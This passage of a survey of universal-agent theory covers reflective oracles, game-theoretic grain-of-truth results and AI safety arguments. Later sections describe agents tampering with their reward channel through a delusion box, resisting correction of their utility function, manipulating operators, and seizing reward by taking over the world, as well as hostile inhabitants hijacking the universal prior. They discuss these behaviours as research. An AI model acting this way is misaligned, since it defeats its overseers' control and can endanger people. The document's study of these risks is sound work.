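*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a more structured model, in which the environment can run any program and each small part of it changes according to the same local rule. Conway's Game of Life is an example, since each cell's next state depends only on its current state and its eight neighbors. An agent is a finite group of cells, some for input, some for output and some for its internal state. If outside cells can affect the internal state only through the input cells, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary one that observes part of a larger world and acts on it.

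This model needs no special rule for damage. A glider that hits the agent enters through the input cells, like any observation, and may leave the internal cells unable to compute anything useful. The agent is also smaller than its world, whereas AIXI has to be larger than every environment it considers. An agent with 100 two-state internal cells has at most 2¹⁰⁰ internal states, while the grid around it is infinite.

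Because such an agent cannot store everything about its world, Lewandowski and colleagues give it the goal of continuing to adapt, which they call interactivity. This goal rewards behavior that becomes more complex but stays predictable from the agent's past. An agent of any size scores lower if it stops learning. In their experiments, deep linear networks sustained more interactivity as they grew, while deep nonlinear networks had trouble sustaining it. A destroyed agent cannot keep adapting, so the goal gives an agent a reason to avoid damage, but the agent may still fail to recognize a danger in time.

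## Predicting other agents and oneself

An agent may share its world with other agents that are trying to predict it. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ, so each wants to predict the other without being predictable.

When two AIXI agents play each other, each agent's mixture consists of all computable opponents, so each expects the other to be computable. Both are wrong, because no program can compute AIXI's actions. Meulemans and colleagues point out that, as a result, the theorem that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth does not apply.

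A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive weight to the truth, including how the other agents behave. We can't fix a prior that lacks one just by adding the missing strategy. If we add player 1's strategy to player 2's hypotheses, player 2's beliefs change, and its best strategy may change too. Player 1's hypotheses may not include that new strategy, and adding it can change player 1's best strategy in turn. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

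### Why a grain of truth matters and is hard to get

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and in an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by doing so. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players who repeat the same game forever can learn to play an ε-Nash equilibrium. Each player must know their own payoffs, see everyone's actions, treat the other players' strategies as independent and have a grain of truth. Then, for any ε above zero, their play eventually becomes almost indistinguishable from an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability 1.

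*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example that meets the condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the game repeats forever, and the players consider only strategies that cooperate until some step t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. If a patient player is sure that the other will start defecting at step 100, the best response is to start at step 99, which is also one of these strategies.

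If we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action, the set may no longer contain a player's best strategy. After both players have defected, it may be worth cooperating once in case the opponent is playing tit-for-tat and will cooperate again, but no strategy in the set does this.

John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that larger sets face a general obstacle. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies has a deterministic best strategy in the set. If the set allows simple changes such as swapping heads and tails, it also contains a strategy for player 2 that always shows the opposite of what player 1 shows, so player 1 loses every round. But if player 1 can learn to predict every strategy in the set, it should learn to predict this one and start winning, which is a contradiction. A solution therefore needs a set in which some random strategies have no deterministic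 substitute.

### Reflective oracles

Two programs that know each other's code cannot predict each other by simulation, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish. A device that answers halting questions about ordinary programs does not help, because it cannot in general predict programs that use it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced a device that can answer questions about programs that use it.

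A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?" T may use random bits and may query the same oracle. The oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

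The third rule resolves a version of the liar paradox. A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. If it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, which is wrong too. Answering yes 70 percent of the time also fails, because the program then outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and the oracle should always have answered no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the third rule allows both answers.

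The oracle also has to handle programs that may never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle treats it as outputting 1 with some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5. Another program can estimate this probability to any accuracy by asking the oracle about different values of p, without running the original program.

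An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Suppose it expects a reward of 0.7 from heads and 0.4 from tails. It constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65, and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. The oracle answers yes, so the agent plays heads. If the expected rewards were equal, the probability would be exactly 1/2 and the oracle could answer at random.

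In matching pennies, this forces both players to randomize evenly. If player 1 showed heads 60 percent of the time, player 2 would always show tails, because tails would win more often. Player 1 would then always show tails, which contradicts the 60 percent. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any one-shot game, agents that choose this way play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. They assume that the agents know the game and each other's programs, and that each agent treats its action as having no effect on the others' choices.

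The proof that reflective oracles exist uses a fixed-point argument. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes to the paradoxical program, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is below 1/2, the rules require x to be 1, and if x is above 1/2, they require x to be 0. If x is 1/2, they allow any value, including 1/2.

The general proof applies this reasoning to all questions at once. A choice of answer probabilities determines how programs behave, and their behavior determines which answer probabilities the rules allow. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one choice produces behavior under which the rules allow that same choice. The theorem requires that an average of two allowed choices also be allowed, which would be false if the oracle could only answer with a definite yes or no.

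This proof does not show how to find an oracle, but Leike and colleagues give a procedure. At stage k, it looks for approximate answers to the first k questions and checks their consistency by running programs for at most k steps. If no extension of its current answers passes the check, it backtracks and tries others. The answers eventually settle, so at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, although none is computable.

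### Solving the grain-of-truth problem

Leike and colleagues fix one reflective oracle and consider every environment that a program with access to it can generate, including all computable environments. This set contains a Bayesian mixture over all its members, because the oracle fills in the missing probabilities of programs that never finish. A program with the same oracle can find the best policy for this mixture. A world that contains such agents is therefore among each agent's hypotheses.

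The oracle avoids Nachbar's contradiction because the best policies these programs can compute may be random. When two actions are equally good, the oracle can randomize between them, and there may be no deterministic policy the programs can compute that could replace the resulting random one.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to Bayesian players with such beliefs. The paper, which Leike and Taylor co-wrote, says that the 2016 version had not fully proved this. If two such players repeatedly play matching pennies and care almost only about the current round, they end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

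This result depends on exact ties. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if we add small random amounts from a continuous distribution to the payoffs, ties have probability zero. The players then don't randomize, and they fail to reach an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this problem because their framework does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to payoffs, and the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until two actions are exactly equal in value. Their theorem therefore gives no guarantee for games with the kind of noise Foster and Young describe.

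### Games that the players do not know

If players also have to learn the game, they may never approach an equilibrium, even when each player's mixture includes the true situation (a grain of truth). For example, suppose player 1 in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins one third. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but Leike and colleagues show that both may have dogmatic priors that make them expect endless punishment for deviating, so neither ever changes.

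Thompson samplers avoid this because they keep exploring. Each player's value approaches the best achievable value in its own environment, which includes the other players. For any ε above zero, the probability that a given player could gain ε or more by changing strategy therefore goes to zero. The players must share a reflective oracle, and the weights in their priors must add up to 1 and be computable to any accuracy, but the players don't need to know the rules or even that other players exist.

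Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to players with different sets of actions and observations. They show that limit-computable strategies can reach approximate equilibrium in every computable game with finitely many players, including games that never repeat, where the results of an action may depend on the entire history. Reflective oracles can also provide the grain of truth that Self-AIXI needs, and Kim and Lee use them in the same way for AIQI.

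An approximate equilibrium can still be a bad outcome. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that two Thompson samplers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may end up always defecting, because that is also an equilibrium. The guarantee also covers only situations the players reach. If they never learn what would happen after some unusual move, they may respond badly to it.

The assumption that agents share an oracle is the hardest to justify. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and must each keep left or right. Under one reflective oracle, both may keep left, and under another, both may keep right. If each driver consults a different oracle, they may crash, even though either oracle would have worked if both had used it. A shared oracle thus solves a coordination problem that real agents would have to solve some other way. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty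 and speculate that members of a common culture might come close to sharing an oracle.

### Agents that include themselves in their predictions

All these agents still treat their own actions as inputs to the world. Meulemans and colleagues instead use a mixture over "universes", each of which describes both the agent's behavior and everything else. When the agent acts, it updates its beliefs on both that action and what it observes next. It chooses among actions by the reward it expects if it takes each one, so it treats its choice as evidence about other agents that may think like it.

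The main example is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. With the payoffs above, an agent that treats the copy's choice as independent always defects, because if the copy cooperates with probability q, defecting gives 1 + 2q on average and cooperating gives 2q. But an agent that knows its copy will make the same choice expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

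The similarity doesn't have to be certain. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.8 to playing against a copy and 0.2 to playing against someone who flips a fair coin. Whatever it does, it expects the other player to do the same with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. The expected payoff is then 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for defecting. The agent cooperates as long as the probability that it is playing against a copy is above one half.

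A preference for short programs encourages such beliefs. Suppose two agents run the same 1,000-bit program. A program for a universe containing both needs about 2,000 bits to describe them separately, but little more than 1,000 if it reuses the code. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. The proof doesn't show that this information is enough to make cooperation worthwhile in any particular game. The information may even leave the agent's predictions unchanged, because different beliefs about universes can lead to the same average prediction.

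The agent also needs a grain of truth about itself, because the true universe includes the agent's own reasoning. Joint AIXI lacks this grain of truth because its hypotheses don't include its own behavior. Meulemans and colleagues provide it by extending reflective oracles to this setting. They also prove that a reflective universal inductor exists. This alternative is a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself.

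In repeated games, such agents converge, up to a small error, to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to other agents' choices. The theorem assumes a grain of truth and that the agent gives every possible history nonzero probability, so that it can evaluate actions it never takes. A similar but weaker result holds when the agents do not know the game or cannot see everything that happens.

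Because the equilibrium is subjective, the beliefs that sustain cooperation may be false. Two agents may cooperate forever because each believes that if it defected, the other would too. Neither finds out whether this is true, because neither ever defects. Under additional conditions, play also approaches an embedded equilibrium, in which the agents act optimally given how similar they really are.

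An agent that uses its own choice as evidence faces other risks. Like the agent in the earlier box example, an embedded agent could become sure where a prize is just by choosing a box, if it gave too much weight to universes in which its choices reflect an expert's knowledge. With a grain of truth, its predictions improve with experience, but that doesn't help with its first decision. Meulemans and colleagues choose this decision rule partly because it allows more cooperation and partly because language models also predict by conditioning on what came before. These are good reasons to study the rule, but they don't show that it gives the right answer when an agent's choice is evidence of something it cannot change.

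## Reward tampering, other goals and arguments about AI risk

AIXI can predict its world accurately and still fail to do what its designers want, because it maximizes the reward signal and not what the signal stands for. Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of people who want an apricot on a plate and use a reward button to train an agent to put one there. They intend a real apricot to be the only way to get the reward, but a capable agent has other ways, such as taking control of the channel that carries it.

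Learning does not correct this. As long as the button works normally, "reward comes from apricots" and "reward comes from a signal on this wire" predict the same percepts. If a fault in the wire makes their predictions differ, the evidence will favor the second hypothesis, because the wire determines the percept. As AIXI learns more about its world, it also learns more ways to get reward without an apricot. According to the wiki page *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued before 2011 that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

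### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this kind of tampering by placing a device, called a delusion box, between the agent and the rest of the world. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action and a program for the box. The box runs the program on each observation and passes the result to the agent. At first it passes every observation on unchanged. The agent does not know about the box in advance, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to think one probably exists.

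They compare four agents that plan the same way as AIXI but have different goals. In the table, ρ(h) is the total prior weight of all environments that fit the history h.

| Agent | Utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward | Sets its reward to 1 forever |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations show that it has reached the goal | Produces those observations |
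| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly | Produces an easily predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), at a fixed time in the future | Avoids constant use of it |

The reward-seeking agent uses the box once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box's existence, where r is the reward it expects per step without using the box. If r is 0.5, this threshold is 2/3. The agent may use the box at a lower probability, because the calculation assumes that it would get the full reward of 1 by ignoring the box if the box did not exist.

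The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence if faking success is quicker than achieving it, because its utility halves with each step of delay. If it can fake the right observations in 3 steps but would need 10 to reach the goal, it uses the box once the box's probability exceeds 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many environments as possible. It wrote the program in the box, so it can't learn much from the program's output. Observing the real world can rule out far more, so the agent leaves its observations alone most of the time. Ring and Orseau present all this as arguments, not full proofs, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers the version that already knows its environment.

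They compare the reward-seeking agent to a person who takes drugs, except that the agent can still reason and observe the world. It only has to replace the reward, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations and so can no longer observe the world.

An agent that did nothing but set its own reward to 1 would be useless but not obviously dangerous. The danger appears when the world can also change the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a reward-seeking agent that can either stay intact or become a "simpleton" that always gets a reward of 0. With the box, an intact agent already gets the maximum reward, so it can gain more only by staying intact longer. Its best policy is then the same as that of an agent whose sole aim is to survive. A goal-seeking agent might likewise look for a safe place to use the box, and Ring and Orseau suggest that it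 could make a place safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

### Utility functions and self-modification

The goal-seeking agent shows that replacing reward with a utility function does not prevent tampering by itself. In general, such an agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

Σ P(h | π) · u(h),

where the sum covers possible histories h and u gives each one a utility. AIXI is the special case in which u adds up the rewards in the history.

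A history also includes the agent's actions, so a designer could give zero utility to every history in which the agent reprograms the box. But the designer would have to recognize every action with a similar effect, such as covering a camera or editing a file. Bill Hibbard proposed applying u to the state of the world that the agent infers from its history. A fake picture of an apricot would then be worthless to an agent whose model showed the plate was empty.

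On his page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but replies that agents with bad models have simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is fair, but accuracy is not enough for an agent like AIXI. Its models are arbitrary programs, and a program can predict camera images perfectly without having any part labeled "apricot". Someone still has to specify how to find the apricot in whichever program the agent comes to believe.

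An agent that can edit its own code could also replace its utility function with one easier to satisfy. In 2016 Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Hutter showed that its choice depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose a chess-playing agent values only winning and expects to win 60 percent of its games. It considers rewriting its utility function so that every outcome is worth 1, after which it would stop trying to win.

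- If it judges the future by the utility function it will have then, rewriting is worth 1 and playing on is worth 0.6, so it rewrites.
- If it judges the future by its current function but ignores the effect of the rewrite on its later behavior, both options are worth 0.6. It has no reason to rewrite its function and no reason to protect it.
- If it judges the future by its current function and predicts its later behavior correctly, rewriting is worth about 0, so it keeps its function.

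They proved that an optimal agent of the last kind changes itself only in ways that keep its later actions optimal by its original utility function. This prevents one kind of tampering, but the agent has the same reason to stop people from correcting a badly chosen utility function.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter apply the same idea to reinforcement learning. Their agent evaluates plans with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by changing that function. This does not stop an agent from feeding false inputs to an unchanged function, which is what the delusion box does.

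### Learning what people value

Nobody knows how to write down a utility function that captures everything people want. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that starts with many candidate functions and learns which one is right. It maximizes

Σ P(h | π) · Σ P(u | h) · u(h),

where the inner sum covers the candidate functions and P(u | h) is the probability that u is the right one, given the history. The designer no longer has to choose one function, but does have to specify what counts as evidence for each.

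If the agent can influence that evidence, it may choose evidence that makes its task easy. Suppose the agent can make tea and thinks people are equally likely to value tea at 1 or at 0. People will send a reward signal that shows which value is correct. If the agent makes tea and leaves the signal alone, its expected utility is 0.5. But if it rewires the signal to show 1 and then treats the signal as evidence, it becomes sure that people value tea at 1 and gives the same cup a utility of 1.

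Everitt and Hutter addressed reward tampering in 2016 with value reinforcement learning, which treats reward as evidence about the true utility function instead of as the goal. The agent may take an action only if the probabilities it assigns to the resulting rewards match those implied by its beliefs about utility. For example, if those beliefs imply that a reward of 1 has a probability of 0.5, the agent may not rewire the signal to make that reward certain. They proved that among the permitted actions, the agent gains nothing by distorting its evidence.

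The rule removes the incentive to cheat, but the result can only be as good as the prior over utility functions. If no candidate is close to what people want, even untampered evidence will lead the agent only to the best of a bad set. The agent must also know which outcomes its actions bring about, so it needs an accurate model, as in Hibbard's approach.

### Seeking knowledge

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it is the only one of their four agents that keeps behaving as its designers intended. But an agent that minimizes ρ(h) can be distracted by noise. Each toss of a coin that the agent already knows to be fair halves ρ(h), so 20 tosses reduce it to about a millionth, though the agent learns nothing about later tosses. The agent could therefore keep watching coin tosses indefinitely. In 2013 Orseau,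 Lattimore and Hutter solved this by having the agent maximize expected information gain, the quantity that guides exploration in BayesExp. Coin tosses give no information gain once the agent knows the coin's bias.

The more serious difficulty is that an agent that wants only to learn has no reason to do anything people find useful, or to avoid experiments that harm them. For example, it might take apart a hospital to see how it works. Behaving as designed is an advantage only if the design serves some purpose, and Ring and Orseau do not address this in their argument.

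### Imitation without reward

Ortega goes further and removes both reward and utility from the definition of an agent. In his March 2026 proposal, where the hypotheses are programs that generate whole interactions, the weight of a program p after a history h is proportional to

w(p) · ν_p(o₁ | a₁) · ν_p(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) · …,

with no factors for the agent's own actions. The agent then chooses its next action a with probability

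Σ w(p | h) · ν_p(a | h).

The agent picks a program at random according to the current weights and does what that program would do. Suppose the agent has watched people pass scissors. If programs that pass them handle first have a total weight of 0.9, the agent passes them handle first with probability 0.9.

Ortega replaces reward with another standard of correct behavior, the action that the world would have produced in the agent's place, such as what a demonstrator would have done next. In his setting, the agent sometimes observes this action and sometimes has to supply it. He proves that the total divergence between the agent's action probabilities and the target's is finite if the target is computable. Large deviations therefore happen only finitely often, and if the target is deterministic, the expected number of mismatches is finite. Like Solomonoff's bound, this result does not limit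 when the mistakes happen or how much harm one of them does.

An imitator has no score to inflate, so it has no incentive to use a delusion box. It would use one only if it expected the people it imitates to use one. But Ortega also proves that his agent can learn any computable behavior, including reward maximization. If it learned that behavior from its data, the incentive to tamper would return. Under this proposal, designers must choose what the agent should imitate instead of choosing a reward.

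### The argument that advanced agents will seize their reward

In 2022 Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that these problems apply to real systems, not only to AIXI. Cohen explains their reasoning in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. To set aside the difficulty of measuring what people want, he imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward.

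Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Either its reward is the number on the box, or its reward is the number that the camera sees. The agent can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The test will favor the camera, and the agent will then want to control what the camera sees for as long as possible. The argument has six premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do.
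2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out with a strong bias toward the box over the camera.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little.
5. If the agent has a wide enough range of actions, some of them would let it take over the world and secure its reward.
6. An advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible.

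The premise about forming hypotheses is plausible for general agents but not for narrow ones. A program that plays a single game can do well without forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen contrasts this with an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each, and must quickly work out what each new game rewards in order to do well.

Whether a rational agent would run the test depends mostly on how far ahead it looks. Suppose it earns 0.8 per step by improving the world, could earn 1 per step by controlling the camera if the camera hypothesis is true, and loses one step's reward by testing. With a million steps left, the test is worthwhile if the probability of the camera hypothesis is above about 4 in a million. With five steps left, it is never worthwhile. Cohen accepts that sufficiently short-sighted agents would not behave as the argument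 predicts. He says he deliberately designed an agent that violates the premise about rational planning, but he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that satisfy it.

The premise about bias is the weakest. For a chess program, Cohen thinks "I get reward for winning" is so much simpler than "I am on Earth, and a computer there rewards me for winning" that the program would never test the difference. But an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers needs only a little more code for the camera hypothesis. In the example above, a universal prior would have to make that hypothesis about 18 bits more complex than its rival to deter the agent from testing it, or about 38 bits if the agent had a trillion steps left. A designer could therefore counter a much longer horizon with a modest increase in bias, but would need a way to control the bias, and the choice of reference machine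 can shift it in either direction.

One might try to create such a bias by covering the camera during training and pressing a button to show that those rewards do not count. Cohen points out that this evidence also fits the hypothesis "my reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button". Repeating such tricks might make the camera hypothesis complex enough for the agent to ignore, and he would like people to study whether this works.

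Cohen argues that the agent would have to take over the world to keep control of the camera, because people would shut it down if they noticed. Even after preventing that, it would gain a little by raising its chance of keeping the maximum reward from 0.999999 to 0.9999999. Its goal includes no stopping point, so it would use all available energy to protect itself, including energy that people need to grow food. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

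This step also depends on a long horizon. With a discount of 0.99 per step, rewards thousands of steps away count for almost nothing, so a takeover that takes that long isn't worth starting. The step depends on the agent's range of actions as well. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes an agent called BoMAI, designed to avoid the reward hijacking that AIXI eventually degenerates into. Cohen describes a design of this kind in which an operator sits with the agent in a sealed room, asks it questions and gives it rewards. The agent counts only rewards that arrive before the door opens, so it has nothing to gain from changing the outside world. It might still manipulate the operator into rewarding false answers, which Cohen considers bad but not a disaster.

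The last premise is reasonable in general, but a stronger player can lose from a bad enough starting position, as a chess engine can when it begins without its queen. Cohen doubts that people could improve their position by having other advanced AI systems guard the agent. If the guards also want to control their own rewards, the agent can offer to secure those rewards in return for being allowed to act. This shows that reward-seeking guards would be unreliable, but not that guards with other goals would be.

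### Do trained networks pursue reward?

All six premises concern an agent that tries to maximize reward. Alex Turner objected in 2022 that training a neural network with reward need not produce such an agent. AIXI is defined to maximize reward, but many training methods use reward only to adjust a network's parameters, making it more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. Suppose a robot gets reward for putting trash in a can. The computations that led it to do so concerned trash and cans, so training strengthens those computations. The resulting robot may care about trash and not about the reward button. It may even avoid pressing the button because further training could change its goal.

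Turner compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but did not make that their main goal. He accepts that AIXI would seize its reward but denies that trained systems approach AIXI as they develop. In 2025 he qualified part of his argument because language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning starts. They may therefore already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

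Cohen replies that it would take tremendous evidence to believe that a system could maximize reward far better than any person without trying to. He also thinks the comparison with evolution is weak. Evolution is slow and selects only on what actually happens, so it has not yet adapted people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world can test a policy in imagined situations and correct it before they arise.

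Neither reply shows that training must produce a desire for reward. In every situation covered by training, a robot that cares about trash may earn as much reward as one that cares about reward, so selecting for high reward wouldn't favor either. Cohen has a stronger reply for agents that must learn new tasks as they go. Such an agent must treat some observation as information about its goal, such as a game score or a user saying "perfect, that's great". It can then tamper with that observation, even if it has no concept of reward.

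Whether a system pursues reward also depends on its algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that Gwern Branwen disputes Turner's claim and considers reward the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner agrees that a system pursues reward if most of its ability comes from an explicit search for actions with high reward, as AIXI's does. They therefore disagree about how closely future systems will resemble this kind of system. Ebtekar and colleagues discuss evidence that neural networks predict somewhat like Solomonoff induction, but this does not settle the disagreement, because a good predictor can serve any goal or none.

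### AIXI as the endpoint of a scale

AIXI can also serve as a model of how capable a superintelligence could be, whatever it wants. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, place three kinds of system on a scale based on the Legg–Hutter measure:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every field. As a guide, it would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.
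- Universal AI, which they define through AIXI, is the endpoint that real systems can only approach.

AIXI is a learning algorithm, so some argue that it should be compared with an untrained network and its training method, or with a trained model only after AIXI has seen the same data. A specialized system may still do better on a particular set of tests. AIXI is sure to win only when the tests are broad enough.

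Genewein and colleagues see no reason in principle for progress to stop at human ability, since this scale continues far beyond it. The scale also has an upper end, which limits how much any system can learn from a given amount of data. They conclude that because of this limit and those from physics and computation, a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

Their most ambitious conclusion is that today's approach, extended with better planning and continual learning, might reach superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle. They infer this because training a large network to predict text is a limited form of universal prediction, and AIXI adds planning to a universal predictor. They call these arguments incomplete and inconclusive, and add that AIXI's theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

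That caution is justified, because the existence of an endpoint does not show how far away it is or whether a particular method leads toward it. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains in intelligence. They also acknowledge that the order of systems on the scale depends on the reference machine, and they use the measure only as an informal guide.

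The scale also measures reward rather than usefulness. Suppose one agent earns 0.8 per step by putting apricots on plates, while another takes over the reward channel and earns 1. In that environment, the Legg–Hutter measure gives the second agent the higher score. A system could therefore score closer to AIXI by getting better at the tampering that Cohen and his coauthors warn about.

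## The argument that the universal prior is malign

The universal prior M averages over all programs, however slow, and some programs simulate whole universes. If a simulated universe has intelligent inhabitants, their actions may affect the program's output. In 2016 Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, argued that such inhabitants could take control of M's predictions and use them to manipulate anyone who relies on M. People who accept this argument call M malign. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts about the argument, dated from June 2018 to April 2025.

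Suppose people give M the data from a camera and base an important decision on its predictions. Christiano's argument then has four premises:

1. Some short programs describe universes in which intelligent life evolves and spreads.
2. Some of the inhabitants want to influence people in other universes who use M. They discover that their own physics is simple, and realize that what happens in their universe therefore affects M.
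3. They work out what the camera will record and make some part of their universe display the same bits. At an important moment, they display false bits that will lead the people to do what they want.
4. The hostile program, which simulates their universe and prints the displayed bits, may be shorter than the honest program, which simulates our universe and prints what the camera records.

If all four are true, the hostile program can outweigh the honest one at the important moment, and M then makes the false prediction.

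The fourth premise is less implausible than it sounds. The hostile program has to simulate beings who in turn simulate us, but the beings run that second simulation themselves, so it adds to the program's running time without adding to its length. The honest program needs many bits to specify the camera's location, because nobody places cameras at spots that are easy to describe in terms of fundamental physics. The table gives illustrative lengths in bits.

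| | Honest program | Hostile program |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and starting conditions | 100 | 100 |
| Where to read the output | 200 | 40 |
| Which user of M to target | none | 140 |
| Total | 300 | 280 |

The inhabitants can display their bits in a place that is easy to specify, so the instructions for reading the output take only 40 bits. They also have to choose a target. If they choose at random among 2¹⁴⁰ users of M, each user gets 2⁻¹⁴⁰ of the program's weight, which has the same effect as adding 140 bits to its length. This is less than the honest program's 200 bits because the inhabitants choose only among data that someone uses for an important decision, while the honest program has to single out the camera from everything in the universe.

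If the hostile program needs 20 fewer bits in total than the honest one, its weight is about a million times larger. Nobody knows the real figures, and if the honest program needed 20 fewer bits, it would have the same advantage.

### How the inhabitants would choose their targets

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) describes this choice in more detail. The inhabitants would consider all the decisions that anyone makes using M, and give priority to those where they have the most to gain. They would also look for people whose reference machine gives their own universe a short description. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring everyone else, the inhabitants multiply their influence on their targets by between a billion and a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits. Participants in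 the debate call this the anthropic update.

Xu also estimates the length of a hostile program, using Conway's Game of Life as the simulated physics. The rules take about 6 bytes in the most favorable programming language, an 8 × 8 starting pattern takes 8 bytes, and instructions for reading one cell at regular intervals take 2 bytes. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu allows for a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate, since nobody knows of an 8 × 8 pattern that leads to intelligent life.

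Xu compares this with the observations behind an important decision, which would contain at least a million bytes. That comparison is too favorable to the hostile program, which should be compared with the honest program instead. The honest program might also compress those observations to a few hundred bits.

Inhabitants who evolve late in their universe's history cannot control a cell from the first step, so they cannot control the simplest outputs. This matters only if it makes their program longer relative to the honest program, which can't use the simplest outputs either because it has to start reading when someone switches on the camera.

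### A weaker claim and a stronger one

In 2018 Vlad Mikulik tried to clear up the confusion about what the argument was meant to prove. Let S be the true data, and let S′ be a sequence that matches S up to the important moment and then continues falsely. Suppose the honest program for S is 300 bits long. Without hostile reasoners, the shortest program for S′ might be the honest program plus 60 bits of instructions for the false part, or 360 bits in total. A hostile program of 320 bits would make S′ about a trillion times more probable, but M would still give S′ only about a millionth of the probability of S.

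Mikulik considers even this effect troubling, because the probability of S′ would no longer reflect anything about the world that produces the data. He finds the effect very plausible for some sequences but doubts that it occurs for most of them. Christiano's claim is stronger, since it requires S′ to be about as probable as S, which means the hostile program has to be about as short as the honest one.

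The weaker claim doesn't need a universe where life evolves, because a program could describe a reasoner directly. Mikulik's main doubt is whether the reasoners would have a motive, since they have little reason to use resources to change M's predictions if they don't believe that anyone will act on them.

### Few errors, but well timed

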